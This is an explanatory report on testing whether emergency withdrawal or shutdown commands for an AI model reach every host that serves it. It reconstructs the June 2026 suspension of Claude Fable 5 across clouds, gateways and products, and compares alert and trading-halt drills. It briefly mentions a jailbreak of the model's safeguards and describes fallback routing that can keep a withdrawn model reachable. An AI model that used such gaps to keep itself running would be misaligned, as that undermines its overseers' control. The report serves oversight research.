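# Testing whether an emergency withdrawal or shutdown command for an AI model reaches every downstream host

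## What a withdrawal command has to reach

In an emergency withdrawal, the developer (the company that trained an AI model) removes the model from use at short notice. The developer may have learned that the model helps people build weapons, or a government may have intervened. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every user worldwide after an order from the US Commerce Department, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026).

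A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them on specialised chips. Users of most commercial models never receive the weights. Their applications send text over the internet to a computer that holds the weights, which computes a reply (a step called inference) and sends it back. Whoever runs the inference can therefore end access by refusing to answer. But several companies may run or resell the same model, and the developer operates only some of the machines.

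A host is a cloud platform that runs the model, a gateway that passes requests on to models run by others, a reseller, or a product with the model built in. The developer's command reaches each host through a separate command path, which is a chain of people, contracts and software. The command can aim for withdrawal or shutdown. Withdrawal makes the model unavailable to users, whether or not anyone keeps copies of the weights. Shutdown stops the computation itself, including work already in progress.

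### Four routes from a user to a model

The shortest route is through the developer's own API (application programming interface), the address and message format that other programs use to reach the model. For example, a software firm's tool for summarising contracts sends Anthropic the text, the name of a Claude model and a key that identifies the firm. Anthropic's servers check the key and the firm's rate limit (how much it may send per minute), pass the text to a machine running that model, and return the summary. Anthropic may rent the building and the chips, but it operates the service. Without anyone else's help, it can cancel the firm's key, refuse every request that names the model, or kill the running processes.

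On Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, the same request goes to machines that AWS operates. According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's Bedrock manual, developers deliver a model to AWS, which then makes a full copy of the developer's software in accounts that the Bedrock team owns and runs. Each developer has one such account in each region where Bedrock is available. Developers cannot enter these accounts, so they see neither Bedrock's logs nor what customers send and receive. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Anthropic staff have no access to the inference machines. Bedrock also sets the conditions of access for each Claude model, and AWS enforces the limits on requests per minute. Customers may ask for up to 5 million input tokens (fragments of words) a minute without Anthropic's approval, which implies that larger amounts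 need it. Neither document mentions a control inside Bedrock that Anthropic could use to shut off a model.

To withdraw a model from Bedrock, Anthropic has to get AWS to act in many places. Anthropic lists 27 regions for this version of the service. Bedrock also receives requests at two separate addresses, and some Claude models are available at only one of them.

AWS also sells a second service, Claude Platform on AWS. AWS's comparison of the two services lists AWS as the operator of Bedrock and Anthropic as the operator of Claude Platform on AWS, and the same split applies to rate limits. On Claude Platform on AWS, AWS handles login, permissions and billing, while the models run on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. Anthropic can therefore withdraw a model there by itself. AWS could presumably block requests too, since they pass through its gateway. "Claude on AWS" could mean either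 service, so a customer who reports using it hasn't identified who can turn it off.

The two services also draw on different pools of computing capacity, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, and customers can run work on more than one platform and switch over when one fails. This improves reliability, but during a withdrawal, stopping the model on one service may just move the traffic to another.

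Gateways automate this kind of switching. OpenRouter, a large gateway, offers more than 400 models and more than 60 providers through one address and one key, and it treats the choice of model and the choice of provider as separate decisions. By default, according to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, it picks the provider for each request based on measured price, speed and reliability. A customer can also set an order of preference. A sample configuration in Nous Research's *Provider Routing*, part of the manual for the AI agent program Hermes, puts Anthropic first, Google second and Amazon Bedrock third, with any unlisted provider as a fallback. If Anthropic refuses a request for a withdrawn model, the next provider may still have it. The gateway can remove the model from its list, and each provider can stop its own machines, but Anthropic by itself can stop only the machines it operates.

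The last route runs through a product with the model built in. According to Anthropic's marketing material, Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, has integrated Claude through Bedrock. When a shopper types a complaint into a help window that works this way, the text travels from the shop's website to Zendesk's servers, then to Bedrock, and on to a machine that AWS runs. The shopper may not know that Claude is involved. To cut off this route, Anthropic has to persuade either Zendesk to stop using the model or AWS to stop serving it.

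Products may also have their own fallbacks. Hermes can switch to a backup provider and model mid-session when the main provider returns an error, and Nous Research's *Fallback Providers* includes failed authentication among the errors that trigger the switch. The backup in its example is a Claude model reached through OpenRouter. If Anthropic cuts off a user whose backup is the same model through another provider, Hermes could restore that user's access moments later.

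| Route | Who runs the inference | Who can end access | What the developer can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Withdraw the model and stop running work |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic; presumably also AWS, at its gateway | Withdraw the model and stop running work |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Ask AWS to act |
| Gateway | One of several providers, often a different one for each request | The gateway for its own customers; each provider for its own machines | Stop only the machines it operates |
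| Product with the model built in | Whichever host the product's maker uses | The product's maker; that host | Depends on that host |

### From slowing one account to switching off

Full withdrawal is a blunt instrument, and a developer has milder ones. The framework for choosing among them comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They sort the measures into five groups:

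- Restrictions on users: the developer blocks particular accounts, or admits only those on an approved list.
- Limits on frequency: a cap on the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of end users or of applications.
- Limits on capability: filters on the output, less text that the model can take into account at once, less freedom to act without instructions, or no further training by customers.
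- Restrictions on use: a ban on high-stakes applications, for instance, or on connecting the model to other tools.
- Shutdown, which in their usage covers several quite different acts.

O'Brien and colleagues put four measures under that last heading: full market removal, powering off the relevant part of a data centre, decommissioning (which can include destroying the data and equipment), and a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it. Full market removal is a withdrawal, while powering off is a shutdown in the strict sense. A developer can do either without the other, so an order to "shut the model down" needs to specify which is required.

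Two invented cases in the report show how the choice might go. In one, a developer finds that people are using its model to run a campaign against a small country's government, so it cuts the number of prompts allowed per hour, except for approved customers such as emergency services. In the other, attackers get past a model's safeguards faster than the developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it removes the model for everyone.

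O'Brien and colleagues worry about the damage that last step can do. Applications break, customers leave for competitors, and in some industries people could die. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anything depended on either by then. The researchers therefore recommend that developers agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance and include the right to restrict a model in their contracts.

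The milder measures become harder to apply as the user gets further from the developer. Blocking an account requires somebody to know whose account it is. Anthropic knows this for its own API. On Bedrock, the cloud company controls access. When AWS suspects abuse, it may question the customer, and it reserves the right to suspend access to any model, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. People who use an application built on the model are harder still to identify, and O'Brien and colleagues think that finding them may require identity checks and agreements to share data. Full withdrawal applies to everyone, so nobody has to identify users, but it requires a complete list of hosts because the model stays in use on any host that is missed.

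The 2023 report recommends that a developer's response plan cover partner companies with access to the weights and the providers of the computers used for inference, and that those partners adopt the same tools and procedures. Its claims apply only to models that the developer or some other upstream party can still cut off. It describes the restrictions as largely unenforceable for a model whose weights anyone can download.

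Three years later, in *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use, including an "off-switch and kill-chain". Ansari defines it as a set of documented procedures for slowing access after misuse, suspending a particular customer, retiring a version of a model with notice, and terminating the whole platform in a catastrophe. Ansari gives it the best of four readiness ratings, "currently deployable".

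The rating records only that a major provider uses the underlying technology commercially, and Ansari states that it does not certify the complete mechanism. There is little supporting evidence for emergency use. Anthropic has a policy for throttling, suspending and finally terminating customers who break its rules. OpenAI gives advance notice before it retires a model. AWS and Google have ordinary procedures for retiring services, and Google adds rules on consent and revocation for certain advanced models. None of these, as Ansari describes them, is a procedure for withdrawing one model from everybody within the hour on machines that belong to several companies. Ansari's entry also cites no company's procedure for terminating a platform in a catastrophe.

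The readiness rating also assumes a cooperative deployer, a company that serves the model, follows its procedures and reports honestly. Ansari judges seventeen of the twenty mechanisms, including the off-switch, inadequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Most hosts are very different. A commercial cloud platform has strong reasons to comply and seems more likely to fail through slowness or confusion than through defiance. Still, a withdrawal that has to pass through other companies depends on the cooperation that the rating assumes.

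### Five events between a decision and a confirmed stop

"The model is off" can mean that the withdrawal was decided, sent, acknowledged, enforced or independently confirmed, and people in a hurry will mix these up. In an invented example, a developer's managers decide to withdraw a model at 12:00, and their staff send the command to a cloud platform at 12:10. An engineer on duty there acknowledges it at 12:15. At 13:05 the platform begins refusing requests for the model in the last of its regions. At 13:20 somebody outside both companies sends a test request to each region and gets a refusal every time. If this platform was the slowest of the known hosts, the time to last host, measured from decision to enforcement, was 65 minutes.

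The acknowledgement at 12:15 is the most likely to mislead. In it, the host said only that it had received the command, and the model went on answering for another fifty minutes. A developer that marked each host as done when it replied would have recorded the withdrawal as complete at 12:15.

Enforcement can also be partial. A host may have acted in most of its regions but missed one, or closed one address and left another open. According to Anthropic, the temporary credentials that customers use on Bedrock last up to twelve hours, so a host that only stopped issuing new ones could leave existing ones working for that long. Long-running agents, programs in which a model works through a task without waiting for a person, raise the same problem. On Claude Platform on AWS, such a session can run for six hours without user input, and Anthropic sets no limit on its own service. A command that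 only blocked new sessions would leave existing ones running.

Independent confirmation of a withdrawal has to come from outside the host's systems because the developer often has no access to them. Anthropic cannot see Bedrock's logs, so it cannot check there when AWS stopped serving a model. It can rely on AWS's report, or it can send a probe, a test request like any customer's, and see whether the model responds.

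Most of these distinctions disappear on the developer's own servers, because the people who decide on a withdrawal, send the command and carry it out all work for the same company and can watch the requests fail on their own screens. A successful stop there tests only that company's staff and software. It doesn't show whether the engineer on duty at AWS understands the message and may act on it at night without a manager's approval, whether the change reaches all 27 regions, or what a gateway does when its preferred provider refuses a request. The result partly applies to Claude Platform on AWS, since Anthropic runs both services and uses the same model names on each, but the platform's separate pool of machines still needs its own check. The result doesn't apply to Bedrock at all. A quick stop on Anthropic's servers may even increase the load on other hosts, as customers' software treats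 it as an outage and tries the same model at the next host on its list.

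## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, hour by hour

In June 2026 Anthropic had to close all of these routes at short notice. On Tuesday 9 June it had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defensive cybersecurity. By Friday, customers could reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's own services, the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, several gateways, and products such as Notion and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

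That Friday the US government placed both models under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disagreed that a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) justified recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

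The order barred only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. All other Claude models stayed available, so hosts had to remove two models and leave everything else running. In its two posts on the withdrawal, Anthropic did not explain what happened to work already in progress.

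### The public record

Nobody appears to have published a host-by-host log of the withdrawal, so this timeline relies on separate company notices. Some come from IsDown and Pingoru, services that copy announcements from companies' status pages and record the time. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's notice, which covered claude.ai and the API. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) reproduces the notice from AWS, *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026) the one from Notion, and *AI Gateway* (2026) the one from Netlify, a web-hosting company with its own gateway. APIYI's *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026) announces a reseller's pause. GitHub (2026) added a note to its launch announcement for Fable 5 in Copilot, and the software company GitLab opened an incident record titled *Duo*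 (2026).

Only two entries, a minute apart, come from test requests. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, ran a script against Anthropic's API that evening. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes the end of the script's log.

Midnight UTC was 8 p.m. in Washington, so the dates are easy to misread. A running list at IsDown (2026) groups notices by American date and puts Anthropic's under 12 June at 00:50 UTC. The UTC date was actually 13 June, since 00:50 UTC on 12 June was more than twenty hours before the directive arrived. Pingoru lists AWS's notice at 01:26 UTC. APIYI's notice supports that time because it was already citing AWS's announcement at 02:25. If 01:26 were US Eastern time, AWS would not have posted until 05:26 UTC.

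| Time (UTC) | Host | What the record contains | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 21:21 | Anthropic | Anthropic receives the directive | Statement by Anthropic |
| 12 June, no hour | GitHub Copilot | Suspension "effective today" in every version of Copilot | Dated note by GitHub |
| 13 June, 00:50 | Anthropic's website and API | Anthropic announces that it has suspended access | Status notice, copied by IsDown |
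| 13 June, 01:01 | Anthropic's website and Claude Code | Both still offer Fable 5 to one user | Observation by Willison |
| 13 June, 01:26 | Amazon Bedrock | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | Status notice, copied by Pingoru |
| 13 June, 01:57:59 | Anthropic's API | Last successful request from one account | Log by Willison |
| 13 June, 01:59:00 | Anthropic's API | First refusal to the same account | Log by Willison |
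| 13 June, 02:25 | APIYI | The reseller pauses supply, citing Anthropic and AWS | Service notice by APIYI |
| 13 June, 03:04 | Notion | Notion announces that it has disabled Fable 5 | Status notice, copied by Pingoru |
| 13 June, 08:25 | Netlify's gateway | Netlify reports that requests are failing | Status notice, copied by Pingoru |
| 13 June, no hour | GitLab | Users get errors, then GitLab removes the model | Incident record by GitLab |
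| No dated notice | Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry, OpenRouter, Vercel, Cursor | See below | Indirect or undated |

GitHub's "today" is imprecise because the company may have dated its note by Pacific time. In that case, the note could have appeared at any point up to 07:00 UTC on 13 June.

### A request every minute

At 01:01 UTC, eleven minutes after Anthropic announced the suspension, Willison could still use Fable 5 on claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He then ran a script to find out when the API would stop responding. It sent the model the word "hi" about once a minute and recorded each reply. The attempts are numbered, so at that pace the script must have started at about 01:20.

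Attempt 36 received a greeting at 01:57:59. Attempt 37, sent at 01:58:59, failed a second later. Anthropic therefore cut off this account, on this route, sometime in the 61 seconds between those two responses. The first refusal came 4 hours 38 minutes after the directive reached Anthropic and 69 minutes after the notice of the suspension.

The error message shows that this request failed because of the suspension. It included text written for the occasion, which stated that Fable 5 was not available, recommended Opus 4.8 and linked to Anthropic's statement. Without such a message, one failed request would normally prove little. APIYI's *claude-fable-5 · AWS Bedrock 503 after 9 PM tonight* (2026) reported to its customers that Bedrock had kept returning error 503, a general code for an unavailable service, to requests for Fable 5 from about 13:00 UTC on 11 June, the previous day. APIYI wrote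 that Amazon staff had confirmed a fault on AWS's side, although AWS's public health page showed nothing. Anyone who tested Bedrock that evening and looked only for a failure would have wrongly concluded that Fable 5 had been withdrawn, more than a day before the government acted.

The log also puts rough limits on how quickly Anthropic acted. The company hasn't published the time of its decision, which must fall between the arrival of the directive at 21:21 and the notice at 00:50. Enforcement therefore reached Willison's account at least 69 minutes and at most 4 hours 38 minutes after the decision. The time to last host was also at least 69 minutes, because his route stayed open for at least that long. The public record gives no upper limit, because nobody knows which host stopped last.

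### Notices that came early and notices that came late

Anthropic's status notice, timed at 00:50, came more than an hour before at least one customer lost access, so logging 00:50 as the time of enforcement would have been wrong for that customer. The notice's title was in the past tense ("We've suspended access"), but in a longer statement the same day Anthropic wrote that it was "removing access", which fits Willison's log better. Anthropic may have posted the notice as its engineers started work, or it may have removed the model from accounts or servers in stages. Neither of its posts explains the gap.

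Netlify's notice, by contrast, came late. At 08:25 the company reported that requests through its gateway were already failing because Anthropic had suspended the model. If Netlify sent those requests to Anthropic's API, they had presumably been failing since about the time Willison lost access, nearly six and a half hours earlier. GitLab's record also shows users running into errors before the company removed the model. On these routes, Anthropic cut off access by refusing requests, and the downstream companies responded afterwards. A late notice from a gateway or a product is therefore not evidence that the model stayed in use there.

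Bedrock is different because Anthropic could not stop the model on AWS's machines by refusing requests to its own API. The evidence for Bedrock is also the hardest to interpret. AWS wrote that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. That statement would have been equally true a minute after Anthropic's message arrived and an hour after the last region had stopped, so it is closer to an acknowledgement of the request than to a report of enforcement. Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* repeated the statement word for word and therefore adds no measurement.

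AWS first described the state of the models themselves on 15 June at 18:13 UTC, writing in an update copied by Pingoru (2026) that both "remain unavailable for all users in all regions". By AWS's account, Bedrock had stopped serving them by then. It probably stopped much sooner, perhaps within minutes of the first notice, and APIYI was already acting on AWS's announcement at 02:25. But no test of Bedrock from that night seems to be public. Pingoru's copy lists only Bedrock in Northern Virginia as the affected component, although AWS's text covers every region. AWS had also launched Fable 5 on Claude Platform on AWS, which the notice doesn't mention, and no separate record confirms when Anthropic stopped the model there.

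There is even less evidence for the other two large clouds, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record the arrival of Fable 5 on 9 June but not its suspension, although Google uses the same notes to announce that it has discontinued other models. Microsoft has left no dated notice either, but The State of AI, a news site, reported that Microsoft's services also lost the model. Anthropic provided better evidence on 30 June, when it promised to "re-enable access" on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. This implies that all three had stopped offering the model, but doesn't show when.

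Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* announces a suspension for all users but carries no date. A monitor run by the firm thinkBOLD tested both Anthropic's API and OpenRouter every five minutes, often enough to time the stop on each, but its public page, *Claude Fable 5 Status*, gives only the day, 12 June. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has left a public trace of the model's return but no dated notice of its removal.

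AWS and GitHub, the two largest outside hosts with a dated notice, announced compliance within hours. The smaller companies in the table did the same within about eleven hours of the directive. None of these notices shows a host refusing or trying to keep the model running. But a host that ignored the request would probably not have posted a notice about it, so the sample leans towards hosts that complied.

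Willison's log can't fill the gap, because it covers one account on one route. Anthropic may have cut off other customers before or after him, and the log doesn't show when claude.ai stopped offering Fable 5. ServeTheHome, a computer hardware site, found the model unavailable in both the API and the desktop app that weekend, which suggests that the withdrawal was general by then. The State of AI wrote that paying companies and free users lost access at the same moment. That may be right, but establishing it would take logs from several kinds of account.

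### What users saw

Anthropic's API responded to requests for Fable 5 with a 404 ("not found") error that recommended Opus 4.8, and did not silently redirect them to that model. A program that asked for Fable 5 therefore stopped working until somebody changed the model's name in its settings, but nobody using it could mistake one model for the other.

LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, an undated notice from another gateway, describes an even clearer refusal. Requests for the model got error 410, the web's code for something that is gone and probably won't return, with a message that the gateway had deactivated the model, although the notice called the suspension temporary. LLM Gateway had offered Fable 5 through both Anthropic and Bedrock, and it stopped offering it through either. It also removed the model from its automatic routing so that its software would not pick Fable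 5 as a fallback for other requests. The notice attributed the suspension to a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic and did not mention the government's order.

At GitLab, the model stayed in the menu for a while after it stopped working. Users who selected it got an error, and the failures raised error rates in GitLab's chat service until engineers deployed a fix that removed the model. They had to pick a replacement by hand. GitLab rated the incident severity 3 and recorded that its alerts cleared after the fix.

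Fable 5 became unavailable in Notion's personal agents. Notion's Custom Agents, which customers set up for particular jobs, switched to Opus 4.8 if they had been using Fable 5, so the jobs kept running. Notion announced the switch on its status page, but customers who didn't check that page could have missed it unless Notion also displayed a message in the product. The State of AI reported that new requests for Fable 5 generally went to a weaker model. Willison's log shows that this didn't happen on his API account, though it could have happened on other services.

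An answer from Opus 4.8 did not by itself prove that a host had withdrawn Fable 5, because Fable 5's safeguards already passed some requests to Opus 4.8 before the suspension. According to AWS's launch post, harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health would receive an answer from the older model.

Anthropic steered all these customers to Opus 4.8. At 02:03 UTC, four minutes after Willison's first refusal, it posted a notice of elevated errors on that model. The sudden extra load may have caused the errors, but the timing could also be a coincidence. IsDown's list has similar notices for one Claude model or another on most days of that week, including two for Opus 4.8 under 8 June.

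### The return from 1 July

Several hosts closed their incident records while the model was still off. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on 15 June. AWS said it was resolving its health event in the same update that described both models as unavailable. Presumably both companies meant that there was nothing left to investigate. A machine-written summary in IsDown's *AI Gateway* (2026) incorrectly states that Netlify's incident ended when access was restored. Access was restored two weeks after Netlify closed the incident.

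Mythos 5 returned first, but only for a set of US organisations whose access the government approved on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, in a letter to Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown, according to Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Anthropic scheduled Fable 5's return to its own services for 1 July and promised to restore it on the three clouds "as quickly as possible".

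The actual order of the model's return is harder to establish than the planned one because Anthropic gave no hour for its own services. Notion closed its incident at 22:08 UTC on 1 July. In *Will Fable 5 be returning in Cursor?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, users complained that they couldn't find the model even though Anthropic had announced its return. Someone later posted that it was live. Microsoft had made Claude generally available in Foundry on 29 June with Fable 5 still missing, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). There is no dated notice of the model's return there. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), a feed of release notes that runs to mid-August, lists new Claude models but not the return of Fable 5.

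Access to Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock returned only partially at first. Classmethod, a Japanese IT company that resells Claude, tested it at 06:50 UTC on 1 July (23:50 on 30 June in California). Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found that Bedrock's catalogue listed the model as active in five regions, up from two before the suspension. A request sent through the US profile, a model name that lets AWS choose among three American regions, succeeded. Requests through the global profile failed three times from Virginia with an internal server error. From Tokyo, the global profile returned an error about data-retention settings, which may have had more to do with the customer's configuration than with the suspension. Info-Tech's roundup for that week still described AWS as working to get Fable 5 back onto Bedrock, which could be consistent with Classmethod's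 results.

Classmethod also tried Mantle, the newer of Bedrock's two addresses, in all five regions and with four versions of the model's name. Every attempt returned 404. Classmethod had not tested Mantle before the suspension, so the errors could mean either that AWS had not yet restored Fable 5 there or that it had never offered the model there.

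## How other fields test emergency systems they rarely use

No AI developer appears to have published an account of rehearsing a withdrawal like the one in June 2026. Several other fields rehearse commands that one organisation issues and many independent ones must carry out. Governments send test alerts through thousands of broadcasters, stock exchanges test the message that stops trading, food companies practise recalls, and the companies that issue security certificates for websites must plan how to cancel them in bulk. Each field has had a failure that was discovered only in a drill or a real emergency.

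### The American alert chain

The Emergency Alert System (EAS) lets the US president speak to the whole country at once through radio and television. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sends the alert. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the rules for the roughly 25,000 radio and television stations, cable systems and satellite services that must pass it on.

In 2011 the alert travelled from station to station. FEMA sent a special code over a secure telephone line to 63 outlets, mostly radio stations, called Primary Entry Points. Each opened a live audio channel to FEMA and broadcast the code and FEMA's audio. Selected local stations listened for the code and rebroadcast the message, and the remaining stations and cable systems in the area picked it up from them. The process could take about 40 seconds, according to the FCC's *Strengthening the Emergency Alert System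 (EAS)* (2013). Volunteer committees in each state wrote the plans that specified which sources each station would monitor.

For years, stations had run weekly and monthly tests and FEMA had regularly checked its lines to the entry points, but nobody had ever sent an alert through the whole chain. The thousands of real alerts about storms and missing children were no substitute for a full test, because they use recorded messages that stations can choose whether to carry. A presidential alert opens a live audio feed, and no president had ever sent one.

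After two trials in Alaska, FEMA sent the live code nationwide on 9 November 2011. Broadcasters had warned the public in advance, and neither FEMA nor the FCC received reports of extra calls to 911. The FCC then collected 16,731 reports from stations and cable facilities. In 82% of them, the station or facility reported receiving the alert.

Failures occurred at several levels of the chain. Three entry points received the alert but didn't broadcast it. A malfunction at the national level added a second copy of the alert's opening code, which garbled or muted the sound at many stations. Some equipment waited three minutes before passing the alert on, because FEMA sent it at 2:00 p.m. but the code listed the transmission time as 2:03. One participant's equipment could not rebroadcast the 30-second test because it could not handle alerts shorter than 75 seconds.

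Several of these weaknesses combined in Oregon. Portland had no entry point, so stations in the west of the state relied on a public radio station, KOPB, that received the alert by satellite from NPR. The sound was poor, and the duplicate code arrived seconds after the first. KOPB's equipment also rejected the location code for Washington, D.C., and cut the alert off partway through, so most stations in Oregon could broadcast only the first few seconds. Nobody had a reason to combine a national alert, a D.C. location code and that satellite route in the weekly and monthly tests, so those tests had not triggered the fault.

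By January 2013, more than a year after the deadline, 61% of broadcasters and cable operators had filed their reports, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. Of those that filed, 82% had received the alert, but only 61% had retransmitted it to other stations as required.

### Three forms and seven later tests

The FCC has since built a standard reporting system around the tests. Participants file Form One before the test, identifying themselves and their place in the chain. Form Two records whether they received the alert and passed it on. Form Three adds the details, including what went wrong. For the test of 17 November 2026, Form One was due by 30 October, Form Two within 48 hours after the test and Form Three by 4 January 2027, according to the Massachusetts Broadcasters Association's *FCC announces nationwide EAS test Nov. 17* (2026). Stations that only repeat another station's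 programmes are exempt from filing, according to Legal 500's *Reminder* (2026).

Splitting the reports this way gives the FCC a count within two days, leaves engineers time to find the cause of a fault, and produces figures that the FCC can compare between tests. The results for 2016 and 2017 come from the FCC's *September 27, 2017 Nationwide EAS Test* (2018). TV Technology's *FCC Issues EAS Test Analysis* describes results for 2018 comparable to those of 2017. The trade publication Radio World reported the FCC's figures for 2019 and 2021, and RBR's *EAS Test Report Released For October 2023 Event* (2024) gives those for 2023.

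| Test | How FEMA sent the alert | Received | Retransmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Live code, by broadcast | 82% | 61% |
| 2016 | Test code, by internet and broadcast | 95.4% | 85.8% |
| 2017 | Test code, by internet and broadcast | 95.8% | 91.9% |
| 2018 | Test code, by internet and broadcast | Similar to 2017 | Similar to 2017 |
| 2019 | Test code, by broadcast only | 82.5% | 79.8% |
| 2021 | Test code, by broadcast only | 89.3% | 87.1% |
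| 2023 | Test code, by internet and broadcast | 96.6% | 93.6% |
| 2026 | Test code, by internet and broadcast | Station reports still due | Station reports still due |

The share of participants who received the alert fell in 2019, when FEMA left out the internet feed it had added since 2011. The internet might be down in a real catastrophe, so FEMA wanted to know how well the older broadcast chain worked by itself. About one participant in six didn't receive the alert. The tests from 2016 to 2018 had hidden much of this weakness because stations that missed the broadcast could still get the alert online.

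Since 2016, FEMA's tests have used a test code and a recorded message, whereas the first test, in 2011, used the president's own code and a live audio feed. The newer tests disrupt less, but they don't appear to check the live feed that a real presidential alert would need.

The percentages cover only participants that reported. In 2017 the FCC expected reports from about 25,900 participants and received them from 19,738, or 76.2%. Of those, 19,069 had completed the form with the results, and 17,519 had passed the alert on, which is 91.9% of the participants with results but about 68% of all those on the FCC's list. The lower figure is probably too low, because the list included some exempt stations, hurricanes had disrupted parts of the country that autumn, and some stations may have relayed the alert without filing. The higher figure is probably too high, because a station that neglects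 its equipment seems more likely to neglect its paperwork.

Some participants didn't know their own role. In the 2017 filings, 543 claimed to be Primary Entry Points, but FEMA counted only 77. Radio World reported that in 2021 the number of stations misreporting their role rose again and the filing rate was 75.3%, slightly lower than in 2017.

The detailed forms made it possible to trace faults through the chain. In Kansas in 2021, one station received a silent alert from a satellite network and passed it on. Of the 41 participants that monitored this station, 32 reported retransmitting an alert without sound. Their equipment had evidently handled the code correctly, but their audiences heard no message. In 2023 the FCC found that fully updated equipment passed the alert on in 95% of cases, compared with 85% for equipment whose maker no longer supported its software. RBR reported that about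 23% of units were running outdated software or could no longer get regular updates.

A high national average can also hide a place where hardly anyone got the message. In 2023, only 20% of participants in the Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory in the Pacific, retransmitted the alert. The islands had five participants, so that may have been a single station. American Samoa's only entry point did not relay the test because its satellite equipment was broken, its general manager told Radio World (*FCC Hopes to Fortify EAS in U.S. Territories*). The station received replacement equipment the following year.

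The law now requires a nationwide test every three years, according to CNN's *This is only a test* (2026). In the latest, on 17 November 2026, stations relayed the alert at 2:20 p.m. Eastern time. An official told CNN that it went smoothly, and Langan wrote in *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups* (2026) that initial reports showed no major technical issues. Those reports are too preliminary to provide a figure for the table. The FCC published its analysis of the previous test in 2024, almost nine months after that test.

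### Germany's failed warning day

Germany held its first nationwide warning day since reunification on 10 September 2020. At 11 a.m. the federal civil protection office was to send a test warning through broadcasters and phone apps, while towns sounded their sirens. The warning reached many users of the government's app about half an hour late, and people in many places heard no siren because their municipality had dismantled its network after the Cold War. The interior ministry declared the exercise a failure the same day.

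The ministry blamed the national message's delay on a large number of warnings entering the system at once, which the plan had not provided for. Local control centres could have tested their connections individually for years without finding the problem, because it appeared only when many of them used the system together. A real disaster affecting several regions could have produced the same surge of warnings.

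The government skipped the 2021 exercise while it worked on the system and held the next one on 8 December 2022. That day it also tested cell broadcast, which sends a message to every compatible phone within range of a mobile mast without an app. Many older phones, and phones without recent software, did not show the warning. But sirens, apps, broadcasters and phone networks all carried it, so around nine in ten people received it in some way, according to official surveys. The government held another warning day each September from 2023 to 2025.

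The surveys measured whether listeners heard the alert. The American forms do not, because a station can report that it broadcast an alert but not that anyone heard it. For a model withdrawal, the closest equivalent to the surveys is a test from an ordinary customer's account.

### Stopping every stock exchange at once

A market-wide circuit breaker halts share trading across the United States when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls too far below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% causes a second pause. Neither pause applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, shortly before the market closes. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

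The halt message travels through the securities information processors, central services that combine prices from all the exchanges into a single feed. Each exchange must stop matching buyers with sellers, while software at hundreds of brokerage firms must recognise the message and deal with orders already on their way. That software must then recognise a second message when trading can resume.

Exchanges can't close the market on a working day for practice, so they test the halt and resume messages outside trading hours. Their rules require designated firms, chosen for their importance to orderly trading, to join at least one industry-wide test a year. Each firm then attests that it was able to, or at least tried to, process the halt message, the resume message and the related market data, and send orders in its usual way after the pause. A firm that couldn't process one of the messages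 must say which one and, if it knows, why.

This attestation makes it easy for a firm to admit a failure, because its duty is to take part and report truthfully, and a broken connection doesn't automatically put it in breach. The exchange can see whether orders arrive after the simulated pause, but it still relies mainly on the firm's word because it can't look inside the firm's systems to confirm that they handled the halt as described. The test is optional for firms that the exchanges have not designated.

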